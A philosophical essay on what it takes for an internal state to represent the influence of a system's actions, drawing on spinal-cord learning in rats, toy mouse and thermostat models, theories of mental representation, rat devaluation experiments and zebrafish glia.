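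On either view, the master rat does not lift its leg. Its brain receives no signal from the shock and cannot move the leg or stop it from moving. Frankfurt's reason is hard to use in a search for agents, however, because we would have to know what the agent is before we could tell whether it was guiding anything. Burge's is easier to apply. A frog that still has its medulla can turn over when placed on its back, which takes coordination of the whole body. Without its medulla, a frog cannot turn over but can still wipe acid from its leg. Burge's condition gives a reason to treat the turning and the wiping differently without first settling whether either frog is conscious.

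But Burge's condition takes the organism as the boundary, which is a choice of frame. The condition gives us a good reason not to attribute to the rat what its lower cord does, but the lower cord and leg may still adapt. An experimenter can test this by drawing the boundary around them instead.

Spinal circuits can still contribute to an animal's own acts. *Autogenic spinal excitatory circuit ensures skilled hand movements in primates* (Kim, Tomatsu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a loop in macaques that carries signals from the hand muscles to the spinal cord and sends excitation back to the same muscles. The loop contributes to the monkey's skilled voluntary movements. For Frankfurt or Burge, such a movement would be the monkey's own because of how the loop fits into the control of the whole animal.

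### Policy, adaptation and representation in the cord

The spinal cord clearly has policies, such as the rules for the stretch and wiping reflexes. This is weak evidence of agency, as it is for pipes and thermostats.

The lower cord and leg also adapt, at least in a narrow sense. Over minutes, and without help from the brain, a rat's leg comes to stay up if hanging down brings a shock. This doesn't happen in yoked rats, which get the shocks regardless of what their legs do. The evidence is weaker than it is for H-reflex conditioning, where opposite rewards produced opposite changes. The shock itself makes the leg flex, so training strengthens a movement that the shock already causes, and Grau and colleagues accept that learning in the cord builds heavily on existing responses. The comparison with yoked rats also never makes a different policy best, because no policy changes the shocks a yoked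 rat gets. A better test would give the shock when the leg is up. If the leg learned to hang down, we could be more confident that the cord adapts to the effects of the movements it produces. If the leg rose even further, the cord would be adapting in only one direction.

None of these experiments shows that anything in the spinal cord represents influence. One candidate is a group of neurons called dI3 interneurons. *Spinal microcircuits comprising dI3 interneurons are necessary for motor functional recovery* describes them as receiving sensory signals and a copy of the activity of the circuits that produce walking. Without the output of these neurons, mice lose a form of short-term adaptation and don't recover the ability to walk after the cord is severed. Neurons that receive both kinds of signal are well placed to compare what the cord commanded with what happened. But a representation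 of influence would have to represent what a command will lead to, and a copy of the command represents only the command itself.

Another candidate comes from cats that step on a treadmill after surgeons have severed the spinal cord. Grau and colleagues report that if a paw keeps hitting an obstacle at the same point in its swing, the leg lifts higher over successive steps and keeps lifting high for several steps after the obstacle is gone. This persistence doesn't by itself show that the cord mistakenly expects an obstacle, because an effect can outlast its cause without any expectation, as when a cushion stays dented for a while after someone gets up.

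## What it takes for an internal state to represent influence

A dent in a cushion and a mouse's memory of slippery ice are both marks left by earlier events, but only the memory seems to be about anything. Carey thought, for a reason he gave in a parenthesis, that whatever guides an agent would have to resemble the memory.

### An action's effects come too late

Spelled out in steps, the argument is:

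1. An action's effects come after the action.
2. Whatever shapes a policy comes before the actions that the policy produces.
3. So an action's effects cannot shape the policy that produced it.
4. Whatever does shape the policy can therefore only represent the action's influence.

The causal graph of the mouse on ice only seems to contradict this. It has arrows from the ice and the cheese to the policy, although the mouse chooses before it slides and slides before it eats. Kenton and colleagues note that these arrows point backwards in time, and compare their definition to Scott Garrabrant's, on which agents are ways for the future to influence the past through the agent's model of the future. But no influence travels backwards. The ice was already slippery last week, when the mouse learned from slipping on it, and the arrow from the ice to the policy leaves out those earlier slips.

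The first three steps are true of any single action. But earlier actions of the same kind have already had effects, and those effects can shape the policy. The last step is weaker because the effects might change the policy without producing a representation of anything.

A toy mouse could choose its moves by drawing a bead from a jar, blue for right and red for left, and then replacing it. Whenever the move leads to cheese, the toy adds another bead of the same colour. If going right leads to cheese more often, blue beads gradually come to dominate the jar. If the ice had reversed the mouse's moves, red beads would have dominated instead. The toy adapts, and the jar holds a trace of past consequences. It is much less clear that the jar represents the fact that going right brings cheese, and the order of cause and effect doesn't settle whether it does.

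Carey may have meant only that we could find at most a representation. He put "representation" in quotation marks and asked whether anything that shapes a policy counts as one. On that reading his argument is sound, but a policy's causes could still represent nothing.

### Influence as a difference between two interventions

In symbols, the influence of doing *a* instead of *b* on an outcome *o* is

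P(*o* | do(*a*)) − P(*o* | do(*b*)).

The mouse going right instead of left has an influence of 0.40 on getting the cheese, but this figure depends on which alternative going right is compared with. If the mouse could also stay in the middle square, which never has cheese, the influence of going right instead of staying would be 0.70.

The "do" matters here as it did for the lawn sprinkler. Suppose that both side squares hold cheese on half of all days, neither does on the other half, and the floor isn't slippery. A mouse that can smell the cheese goes right when it is there and left when it isn't. A record of its moves and meals would show a difference of 1, because it always finds cheese after going right and never after going left. But its choice has zero influence, because on any given day both directions lead to the same result.

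### Cues, values, predictions and causes

Several kinds of internal state could help a mouse choose well. The simplest responds to a cue, such as the smell of cheese from the right. That state carries information about the cheese's location, but it would be the same even if moving right no longer took the mouse to the cheese.

A stored value for an action is a number that records how rewarding the action has been, such as 0.70 for going right. It reflects both the ice and the cheese without separating their effects.

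A prediction of what an action causes does separate them. For example, the prediction might be that choosing right puts the mouse in the right-hand square three times out of four, whatever that square contains. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) describes a prediction of this kind that helps control reaching. A copy of the motor command goes to a forward model, which estimates where the limb is likely to end up. The brain can compare that estimate with the target and correct the command before any signal comes back from the limb.

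A mouse that also represented itself as the cause could tell whether it slid right because it pushed off or because someone tilted the floor. A mouse could predict the results of its own moves very well without being able to tell these apart, so representing influence does not require representing oneself as the cause.

We can tell a stored value from a prediction by showing the mouse that the cheese is now usually on the left, without letting it act. A mouse with only stored values still goes right and finds cheese with probability 0.30. A mouse that can combine its prediction with the new location goes left. Researchers call the first method model-free and the second model-based.

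### Do stored action values count?

A simple reinforcement learner keeps a value *Q* for each action and, after taking an action, changes that action's value to

*Q* + 0.1 × (reward − *Q*).

If the reward is 1 for cheese and 0 otherwise, the learner's values on the mouse's ice will hover around 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left. The influence of the choice is the difference, about 0.40. If the ice then starts to reverse moves, and the learner keeps trying both directions equally often, the average values will cross after about seven tries of each. Until then, the learner ranks the two directions in the wrong order.

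So in this simple case the stored values seem to represent the influence of the learner's actions on its reward. Shea takes a similar view of a more complex circuit, proposed by Rafal Bogacz, which uses sensory evidence to calculate the probability that each available action will be rewarded. The circuit acts when one of these probabilities passes a threshold. Shea treats these probabilities as representations that can be more or less accurate.

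But the values only summarise what has followed each action. A learner that goes right on good days and left on bad ones will learn a value of 1 for right and 0 for left, and badly misjudge its influence. It has to go left on some good days and right on some bad ones to learn what its influence is. The values also don't distinguish the ice from the cheese, so the learner represents its influence on reward but not on where it ends up.

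The jar of beads holds less information than this, because nothing in it settles at a level that corresponds to how much better one direction is. The majority colour corresponds to the better direction, but in the long run blue beads make up nearly the whole jar whether going right is much better or only slightly better.

### Three theories and one mouse

Cognitive scientists posit mental representations to explain how a system manages a task. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes them as entities inside the system that stand for other things, often outside it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a physical state stand for something, so it is useful to compare their theories by applying them to the same state.

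Suppose a mouse keeps a running estimate, *s*, of how often it moves the way it chose, perhaps as the firing rate of some group of neurons. The estimate rises after a move that goes as chosen and falls after a slip. The mouse can also smell which side the cheese is probably on. It heads towards the smell if *s* is above one half, and if *s* is below, it heads away and relies on slipping. If *p* is the true probability of moving as chosen, the influence of choosing a side on ending up there is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. On ice where *p* is 0.75, the influence is 0.50. An estimate of how slippery the ice is therefore also serves as an estimate of this influence.

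Dretske's theory of representation starts from natural signs, which carry information about something because they are reliably connected with it. According to Metapsychology's review of Ruth Millikan's *Varieties of Meaning*, Dretske holds that a natural sign becomes a representation when carrying that information is its function. The mouse's cold paws carry information about the ice, but that isn't their function. The estimate *s* would be a representation if learning had given it control of the mouse's choices because it indicated how slippery the floor was.

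Millikan objects that the producing mechanism's purpose isn't to produce natural signs, though it does produce them when it performs its function in the normal way. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) treats the function of a type of thing as what it has done that explains why it keeps being reproduced. A state is descriptive if whatever uses it can succeed in the way it was designed to only when some condition holds. The part of the mouse that picks a direction uses *s*, and it will find cheese in the way it was designed to only if the floor is about as slippery as *s* implies. So *s* describes the slipperiness of the floor, and misrepresents it when the floor is much more or less slippery than that.

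A directive state, by contrast, has the function of bringing something about, as a blueprint does. Millikan thinks the most primitive representations are descriptive and directive at once, and she calls them pushmi-pullyu representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. A hen's food call means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat it. The chicks run to the food when they hear the call, without first working out what to do.

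*s* would be of this double kind if a low value did nothing except make the mouse stand still. But the mouse combines *s* with the smell of cheese and may or may not stand still, so *s* is purely descriptive, a kind of representation Millikan considers more sophisticated. The distinction matters for influence because a double representation can guide behaviour well without any comparison between actions. For example, the call gets the chick to the food without carrying any information about what would happen if the chick stayed where it was.

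The distinction might not hold. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are both descriptive and directive, theories like Millikan's imply that all representations are. *s* would then be directive as well, however the mouse used it. Shea instead says that a state describes a condition if the condition's holding helps explain the system's success in some way that doesn't depend on the state having produced it. The mouse's estimate meets this criterion because the estimate doesn't make the floor slippery.

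Shea's definition also allows a command to describe its own effect. When someone raises an arm, other parts of the motor system tense the legs and pelvis before any feedback arrives, relying on the command as a sign that the arm will soon be up. Shea concludes that the command both directs the arm to rise and describes it as raised. Similarly, the spinal neurons that receive a copy of the walking command might also represent where the leg is about to be, if other circuits relied on that copy as a sign of the leg's upcoming position.

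Shea's general account starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system brings about in varied circumstances and that natural selection, learning or the organism's survival has helped to establish. In Egan's summary, an internal state is a representation if it meets two further conditions. It must correlate or correspond in structure with something relevant to the task, and the system must process it by an algorithm that is crucial to performing the task. Finding cheese on different floors is a task function for the mouse. Its estimate correlates with how slippery the floor is, and the mouse finds cheese by a small algorithm that compares the estimate with one half and then with the smell.

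As a rough test of what a state represents, he asks which of its correlations would most improve performance if strengthened. Suppose *s* correlates with both the slipperiness of the floor and its temperature. A tighter correlation with slipperiness would directly get the mouse more cheese, while one with temperature would help only to the extent that cold floors are slippery. So *s* is a better candidate for representing slipperiness than temperature.

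All three theories depend on history, so they face Ludwig's objection about the man who had existed for only five minutes. If a mouse formed by accident, with *s* already in place, Shea would say it had no successes or failures, and so no representations, until it had interacted with the world for a while. It would be odd if the mouse could be wrong about the ice only after it had found some cheese, so it seems better not to build history into a test for representations of influence.

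### Relays and stand-ins

In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey argued that scientists apply "representation" to many things that merely relay causes. As Ward (2026) explains in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ramsey demands that an account of representation say what a state does in a physical system that makes it function as a representation. Responding reliably to something is not enough. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but Ramsey denies that its role is to represent them.

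The same complaint could apply to the mouse. Slips lower a firing rate, and a low firing rate reverses the mouse's direction. A physiologist could describe every step without mentioning an estimate.

Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. A spinal motor neuron that makes a muscle contract is just a trigger, but a state in a monkey's premotor cortex that leads the animal to grasp things, with whichever fingers and movements suit the object, represents grasping. Describing the state as a representation of grasping explains how the monkey reliably gets hold of things that require different movements.

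The mouse's estimate is descriptive, but a similar comparison helps. Suppose an experimenter lowers *s* from 0.75 to 0.25 without changing the ice, and separately replaces nearly all the toy mouse's blue beads with red ones.

| Side that smells of cheese | Best direction if the ice really reversed moves | After lowering *s* | After adding red beads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Left | Left | Left |
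| Left | Right | Right | Left |

Lowering *s* makes the mouse behave as if the ice had changed, wherever the cheese is. The red beads have this effect only when the cheese is on the right. The easiest way to predict what the mouse will do is to treat *s* as a stand-in for the ice. Describing *s* as a relay from slips to leftward movement would be wrong, because lowering it doesn't always produce the same movement.

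### A test in four parts

These accounts suggest four conditions for an internal state *R* to represent the influence of a system's actions:

- *R* varies with the influence, given time to learn, even when the usual cues stay the same.
- *R* drives the policy, so that setting *R* to different values produces different policies.
- Changing *R* alone changes behaviour as if the influence had changed, in all the circumstances where the influence matters.
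- *R* can be mistaken in ordinary use, so that its value fits a different influence from the actual one and the policy follows *R*.

In symbols, let *r*′ be the value that *R* normally settles at when the influence is *i*′. The condition about changing *R* alone then requires that

P(policy | do(influence = *i*, *R* = *r*′)) = P(policy | do(influence = *i*′)).

An experimenter may have to apply this to several states together. If the mouse had two copies of its estimate and used their average, changing one copy would move its behaviour only part of the way.

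Holding the cues fixed excludes states that respond only to appearances. Suppose a mouse inherits a rule to head away from cheese whenever the floor is shiny. Most shiny floors where it lives reverse its moves, so the state that registers shininess usually correlates with influence and controls the right behaviour. But if someone gave the floor a better grip without changing its shine, the state would stay the same however long the mouse lived there. The state responds only to the shine, and evolution produced the fit between shine and behaviour.

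Errors can occur even without the experimenter's interference. If the mouse bases *s* on its last four moves and slips a quarter of the time on the ice, at least three of those moves will be slips about 5 per cent of the time. The mouse will then head away from the cheese even though the ice hasn't changed.

The ordinary thermostat fails this test because its metal strip bends with the temperature, not with what the heater does. The strengthened connection between nerve and muscle in the trained rats' legs resembles the jar of beads. It helps hold the leg up, and would do so even if holding it up caused the shock.

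More surprisingly, the thermostat that swaps its two settings after three failures in a row appears to pass the test, which would mean that a single stored bit represents which setting warms the room. The bit stores whether the thermostat has swapped, and it changes when crossed wires make red cool the room. After the swap, the thermostat chooses blue in a cold room and red in a warm one, which suits crossed wires. It can also swap by mistake, as on the freezing night.

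Ramsey would probably call this bit a relay. *Representation Re-construed* offers one way to exclude it, defending the idea that reliable detectors can be representations, but only in systems we construe as organisms. That would exclude the thermostat, along with any trained network that nobody chose to regard as an organism. A search for agents shouldn't depend on that choice. It seems better to accept that the thermostat represents one fact about its influence, and that this is very little.

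### How accurate must the belief be?

The four conditions make accuracy less important than Carey's question about the ant's belief suggests, because a representation must be able to be wrong. If *s* were stuck at 0.75 on every floor, it would be perfectly accurate on the original ice but would represent nothing about it. An estimate that follows changes in the ice but is always 0.1 too low is never accurate, yet it still qualifies as a representation.

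A representation can be wrong most of the time. Millikan's example is the eyeblink reflex, which may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Shea discusses prey animals that run from noises when there is usually no predator. Both responses are worth having because the rare successes matter so much. So the threshold for representation can't be that a state is right more often than wrong.

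We could instead ask how much the state helps. Suppose the mouse moves as it chose with probability 0.75 on half the floors it meets and with probability 0.25 on the other half, and the cheese is on the side that smells of it nine times out of ten. Let *r* be the proportion of the time that *s* is on the correct side of one half. The mouse's chance of cheese is then

0.70*r* + 0.30(1 − *r*) = 0.30 + 0.40*r*.

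A mouse that ignored the ice would get cheese half the time. The mouse gets it 52 per cent of the time when *r* is 0.55 and 66 per cent when *r* is 0.90. At 0.50 the estimate makes no difference, and below 0.50 the mouse does worse than if it ignored the ice. Above 0.50 the benefit rises linearly, with no threshold at which a useful correlation becomes a representation.

Measuring accuracy more finely doesn't produce a threshold either. For states that represent probabilities, Shea replaces the distinction between correct and incorrect with degrees of accuracy. One measure he considers appropriate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as the represented one fits the true one less well. On ice where the true probability of moving as chosen is 0.75, it gives these results:

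| Mouse's estimate | Divergence from the truth, in bits | Direction if the cheese smells on the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0 | Right |
| 0.60 | 0.07 | Right |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | Left |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | Right |

The estimate of 0.99 is the least accurate by this measure, because it implies that slipping, which is common, almost never happens. Yet it leads the mouse to the right choice, while the more accurate estimate of 0.40 leads it to the wrong one. The mouse chooses well on this floor only if its estimate is above one half, but a mouse that estimates 0.40 still has a representation of the ice, although a poor one.

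What a state represents can also be somewhat indefinite. Shea thinks this happens when several slightly different interpretations explain a system's success equally well. The mouse's choices depend only on whether *s* is above one half. So if *s* had no other use, we might say that it represents an exact probability or just that the ice usually holds, and the mouse's behaviour would fit both.

The test therefore clearly rules out a state that doesn't vary with influence, or one that can be changed without affecting behaviour. Other states represent influence to some degree, up to a perfect estimate. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer for these has to choose a threshold that suits their purpose, such as requiring that the state improve the mouse's chance of getting cheese by at least 10 percentage points.

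What the ant's internal state responds to matters more than how many enemies the ant expects. To find out what it responds to, an experimenter would have to change how much fighting affects the queen's survival, keep the enemy's smell the same, and see whether the state changed. Carey's other suggestion, a desire to save the queen, would be directive, so Ward's condition applies. If the state can only make the ant bite, it is a trigger. It would be a better candidate for such a desire if it made the ant bite in some circumstances and block the entrance or help move the queen in others.

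## Rats, zebrafish and ants

Since about 1980, psychologists have run experiments that change what a rat's actions achieve or how much the rat values the results. These experiments provide some of the best evidence that an animal can represent what its actions cause.

### Food that has gone bad

A rat might press a lever because it wants food and expects pressing to bring it. Psychologists call this goal-directed behaviour. It might also press because earlier rewards have strengthened its tendency to press whenever it is in the test box, without expecting anything. They call this a habit. We can't tell the two apart by watching as long as the rat is hungry and the food keeps coming.

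Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two by making the food unpleasant. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and received a second kind regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The researchers then taught half the rats to dislike the food they had earned and the other half to dislike the free food. They made the rats ill with an injection of lithium chloride, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. All the rats were then given the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

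The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been ill and had learned to dislike a food they ate during the experiment. They differed only in whether pressing had produced that food. Adams and Dickinson also checked, in later sessions when pressing produced food again, that the two aversions were about equally strong.

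It is essential to withhold food during the test. If pressing had produced the nasty food, the rats could have learned to press less each time they got it, and a single stored value for pressing would have been enough to explain the change. Without food, a stored value would not be expected to fall further in one group than in the other. The rats had to combine their knowledge that the lever brought this food with what they learned later about the food, as the model-based mouse did when the cheese moved.

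The lever is disconnected during the test, so pressing it has no influence on food, yet the rats press it for a while. Those that still like the food press more, which makes sense only if they expect pressing to produce it. So every rat in the test is also acting on a false expectation.

### Finding out that the food is bad

A rat can fail this test even though it knows what the lever does, because it hasn't yet found out that the food is bad. Balleine and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and became ill straight afterwards. The rats pressed less in the test only if they had tasted the sugar water again between the illness and the test. Similarly, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making hungry rats less hungry did not detectably change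 how much they pressed in a test without food, unless they had previously eaten the pellets while less hungry.

An animal can also pass the test for the wrong reason. In the 2005 study, 16 rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Half received the injection immediately after the session and half six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water given, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the groups did not differ in the first action. In a second experiment, giving the rats another taste of the sugar water reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

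The researchers suggest that the two actions depend on different processes. The second action comes just before the reward, so it may depend partly on a Pavlovian attraction, like a dog's attraction to the bowl that usually holds its dinner. That attraction could fade when the food goes bad, even if the animal didn't know that its action produced the food. The first action seems to depend on how good the rat has found the reward to be. So a devaluation effect is better evidence of a representation of influence if the action comes well before the food.

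Another safeguard is to give the animal two actions that earn different foods. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which a rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water, and then gets as much as it wants of one of them. If the rat then avoids only the action that used to earn that food, the reason can't be that it has come to dislike the box or lost interest in food generally.

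### Food with or without a press

Devaluation changes how good the food is but leaves the lever's influence as the rat learned it. The causal definition of an agent concerns the opposite change, in which the food is just as good but pressing no longer makes a difference. Psychologists call this contingency degradation. The influence of pressing is the chance of food with a press minus the chance without one. An experimenter could reduce it by making presses produce food less often, but then the rat would also receive less reward for pressing. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes a better way, which is to keep the chance of food with a press fixed and raise the chance without one. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, did this with 57 rats that pressed a lever for water. He divided time into seconds and set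 one probability of water for any second with a press and another for any second without one. These probabilities didn't depend on how fast a rat pressed or on anything else that might have affected the rat, so the observed difference between them was the true influence of pressing.

Suppose food arrives with probability 0.05 in any second when a rat presses and never arrives otherwise. If the rat presses in 20 seconds out of every 60, it gets 20 × 0.05 = 1 pellet a minute on average. Now suppose free food also arrives with probability 0.05 in each second without a press. The rat then averages 20 × 0.05 = 1 pellet from the seconds with a press and 40 × 0.05 = 2 from the rest, or 3 a minute. If it stopped pressing, it would still average 60 × 0.05 = 3.

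| Chance of food with a press | Chance of food without a press | Influence of pressing | Pellets a minute, pressing in 20 seconds | Pellets a minute, never pressing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

In every row, the rat gets food after one press in twenty. If food simply strengthened whatever the rat had just done, it would strengthen pressing as much in the third row as in the first. But according to Balleine, rats and people are highly sensitive to differences like those between the rows. They tend to stop responding when the outcome is equally likely whether or not they respond, and a negative influence, as in the last row, should make them stop sooner. People also change their judgments of how much their action causes the outcome.

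There are simpler explanations for the rats' behaviour. Free food makes a rat less hungry, and it may keep the rat at the food tray, away from the lever. In 1998 Balleine and Dickinson published a version of the experiment that controls for both. A rat again has two actions that earn different foods, but only one of the foods is also given free. Hunger and time at the tray should affect both actions equally, but only the action that earns the free kind becomes less frequent. Later studies use the same design. In *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*, for example, rats had ten days of training in which both actions still earned food but one no longer predicted it.

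This version is also harder to explain with stored values. Suppose a lever press has a 1 in 20 chance of earning a pellet, a chain pull has a 1 in 20 chance of earning sugar water, and free pellets arrive at a steady rate whatever the rat does. If the rat likes both foods equally, the total reward after a press is the same as after a pull. A learner that recorded only these totals would have no reason to give up the lever but keep pulling the chain. But the rat might have grown tired of pellets after eating so many, which would make the lever less rewarding. So the result is consistent with the rat knowing which action brings which food, but doesn't quite prove it.

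A learner with stored values would pass the simpler version with one lever, because it would record 0.05 for both pressing and waiting and so have no reason to press. But it would fail the devaluation test. A rat that had only noticed that pressing and pellets go together would pass the devaluation test but might keep pressing when free pellets arrived. We therefore need both tests to show that a rat represents which food pressing brings and whether pressing makes any difference to getting it.

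Brain damage can remove one of these abilities and leave the other intact. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* cites experiments in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures, which are important for memory, no longer responded to contingency degradation but still responded to devaluation. Balleine and his colleagues found that rats lost both abilities after damage to any of three connected areas: the prelimbic cortex, part of the striatum beneath it, and part of the thalamus. These rats went on responding as if neither the food's value nor the contingency had changed.

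These injuries show that the rat's flexibility depends on a particular circuit. A much stronger test of whether the circuit represents influence would be to set it to a different value, so that a rat expected sugar water from a lever that had always given pellets, and see what the rat does. Injuries are weaker evidence because disconnecting a thermostat's sensor also stops the thermostat from responding to temperature, whatever the sensor represents.

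### What practice does to a rat

After enough practice, rats may keep pressing a lever for food they would refuse to eat. The usual interpretation, as Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, is that the box or some other cue has come to trigger the press directly, so the press no longer depends on how much the rat values the food.

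Whether rats form a habit depends on more than the amount of practice. Rats that can press throughout a long session may form one after about 360 rewarded presses. But when Bouton's group rewarded presses only during a 30-second tone, rats were still goal-directed after about 1,054. Only about half the tones included a reward. The researchers also compared rats that received a reward during every tone with rats that received one during only some, keeping the number of rewarded presses equal. Only the rats rewarded during every tone formed habits. Bouton suggests that rats stop attending to what they are doing once its reward has become predictable.

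An older theory, from Dickinson, is that habits form when pressing faster brings hardly any more food. This happens on interval schedules, where a reward becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it. On ratio schedules, which reward a certain proportion of presses, a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control didn't weaken with long training on ratio schedules and appeared to strengthen.

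Dickinson's theory makes sense if habits replace a representation of influence that has stopped being useful or has become hard to maintain. A rat that presses a lever at a steady rate all day rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it can't tell how much of its food depends on pressing.

But interval schedules don't always produce habits either. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) trained rats for 15 sessions with two levers that appeared in turn and earned different foods. Each of the three experiments used 24 rats. In the first, rats on a rich schedule could earn a reward every 15 seconds on average, and collected about 1,400 in total. Rats on a lean schedule could earn one every 90 seconds, and collected about 470. When the researchers made one of the foods unpleasant, the lean group pressed less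 for it, but the rich group didn't.

They then swapped the totals by changing how long each lever was available, so that the rich group collected about 470 rewards and the lean group about 1,400. This time both groups pressed less for the unpleasant food. So neither 1,400 rewards on a lean schedule nor 470 on a rich one were enough to produce a habit. The exact boundary is uncertain with about a dozen rats in each group, but we clearly can't infer from long training alone that a rat has stopped taking account of the outcome of its actions.

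A habit also doesn't erase what the rat knew. Bouton describes overtrained rats that became sensitive to devaluation again after a single session in which the lever produced an unexpected kind of food. Giving the rats free access to an irrelevant food just before the test, or moving them to a different box, had the same effect. He concludes that the habit suppresses the earlier knowledge in the place where the rat formed the habit. These results are hard to reconcile with a recent mathematical model, which assumes that habits erase that knowledge.

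So an overtrained rat that fails the devaluation test may still have an internal state that stands for what pressing brings, but that state isn't guiding its pressing at that moment. By the four-part test, the state doesn't count as a representation of influence while the rat is acting out of habit, because changing it wouldn't change the policy. It may count again when the rat moves to another box. An animal may therefore have a representation of influence in some situations and not in others.

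The overtrained rat is also still an agent by the causal definition, at least over minutes or hours. Balleine notes that rats with a habit quickly change how they behave if pressing starts to produce something unpleasant. They need to experience the new consequence first, whereas a goal-directed rat can adjust before its next press.

### When the test itself fails

Longer training has not reliably made people's behaviour more habitual. In a well-known experiment, volunteers who had practised for three days kept pressing a key for a snack even after eating enough of it that they should have been tired of it, while volunteers with one day of practice pressed less. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. In two of them, most people kept responding even after short practice, and the researchers concluded that the task produces habits within a day.

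Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think many of those people still wanted the snack. They might have been planning to eat it later, or pressing out of boredom. So the researchers used money instead, and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Of the 107 students they analysed, 55 had one day of practice and 52 had three. The length of practice made no difference, and most students behaved in a goal-directed way. For those who seemed to be acting out of habit, the devaluation was more likely to have worked poorly or been misunderstood. The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that a contingency test didn't reveal an effect of long practice either.

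This doesn't overturn the findings in rats, since rats that had learned to dislike a pellet refused it but still pressed. But it makes a failed devaluation test weaker evidence than a successful one. If an animal presses less for a food it has come to dislike, and the controls are good, it must have connected the press with the food. If it presses as much as before, it might have a habit, but it might also still want the food or not have found out that the food is bad. Using meals instead of illness to devalue food raises the same problem, so *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* checked that the mice had eaten similar amounts in each condition before comparing how often they pressed.

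### A fish that gives up

In most experiments on rats, researchers infer the animal's internal state from its behaviour. Larval zebrafish are small and transparent, so researchers can observe activity in much of the brain while an action loses its influence.

When a zebrafish swims forward, the scene around it should appear to move backward (Simons Foundation, *Frustrated Fish Reveal Glia’s Computational Role in Motivated Behavior*, 2019). In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) put larval fish that could not swim forward into a virtual scene. Normally the scene moved whenever a fish tried to swim. The researchers then stopped the scene from responding to these attempts. After tens of seconds of failed attempts, the fish stopped trying. They stayed passive for about as long and then tried again.

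Some neurons that release noradrenaline, a chemical linked to arousal, responded specifically to failed attempts. They passed the signal to radial astrocytes, a type of glial cell. Glia are the nervous system's non-neuronal cells, and biologists long thought they mainly supported neurons. Calcium in the astrocytes rose with each failure until the astrocytes suppressed swimming. The researchers also destroyed some of the cells in this pathway and artificially activated others, so the evidence is more than a correlation. According to Janelia Research Campus, where the work was done, fish with overactive astrocytes spent more than half their time passive, though normal fish rarely pause.

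*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* describes a later version in which the fish's head is fixed in a gel while its tail moves freely. Stripes beneath the fish drift steadily forward, which makes it swim to keep up. In one condition, each swim shifts the stripes backward, as if the fish had advanced. In the other, swimming doesn't affect the stripes. The forward drift is the same in both conditions, so the noradrenaline neurons can't be responding to it alone. They must receive information about both the attempt to swim and what the fish saw afterwards.

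Calcium in the glia builds up with failed swims. If the glia were simply making a tired fish rest, it should build up with successful swims too, since they also take effort. So the calcium carries information about whether swimming works, which is much closer to influence than a copy of a motor command is.

It still isn't a straightforward record of influence. Suppose that the fish tries to swim once a second, each failure adds one unit of calcium, and 5 per cent of the calcium drains away every second. If every attempt fails, the level after *n* attempts is

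20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

If the fish gives up when the level reaches 12, it will do so after 18 failures. If every other attempt succeeds, the level settles at about 10 and the fish never gives up. While the fish is still trying, the level is a reasonable estimate of how often swimming has recently failed. But once the fish stops, the level in this model falls with time alone, by half in about 14 seconds, even though the fish has learned nothing new about whether swimming works.

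That may be a good arrangement, because a fish that never tried again couldn't find out that swimming had started to work. It also means that the state can be wrong in both directions. The fish would stay passive even if the scene started to respond again two seconds after the fish gave up, and it would try again even if the scene stayed disconnected.

The glia might also be counting unsuccessful swims without registering whether swimming makes a difference. An experimenter could test this with a yoked fish, like the yoked rats in the spinal experiments, which would see a copy of the scene that another fish controlled. If the scene shifted backward often, many of the yoked fish's attempts would happen to precede a shift. If the fish kept swimming, its glia would seem to be counting failures. If it gave up, as a rat gives up pressing when pellets are free, the case for a representation of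 influence would be stronger.

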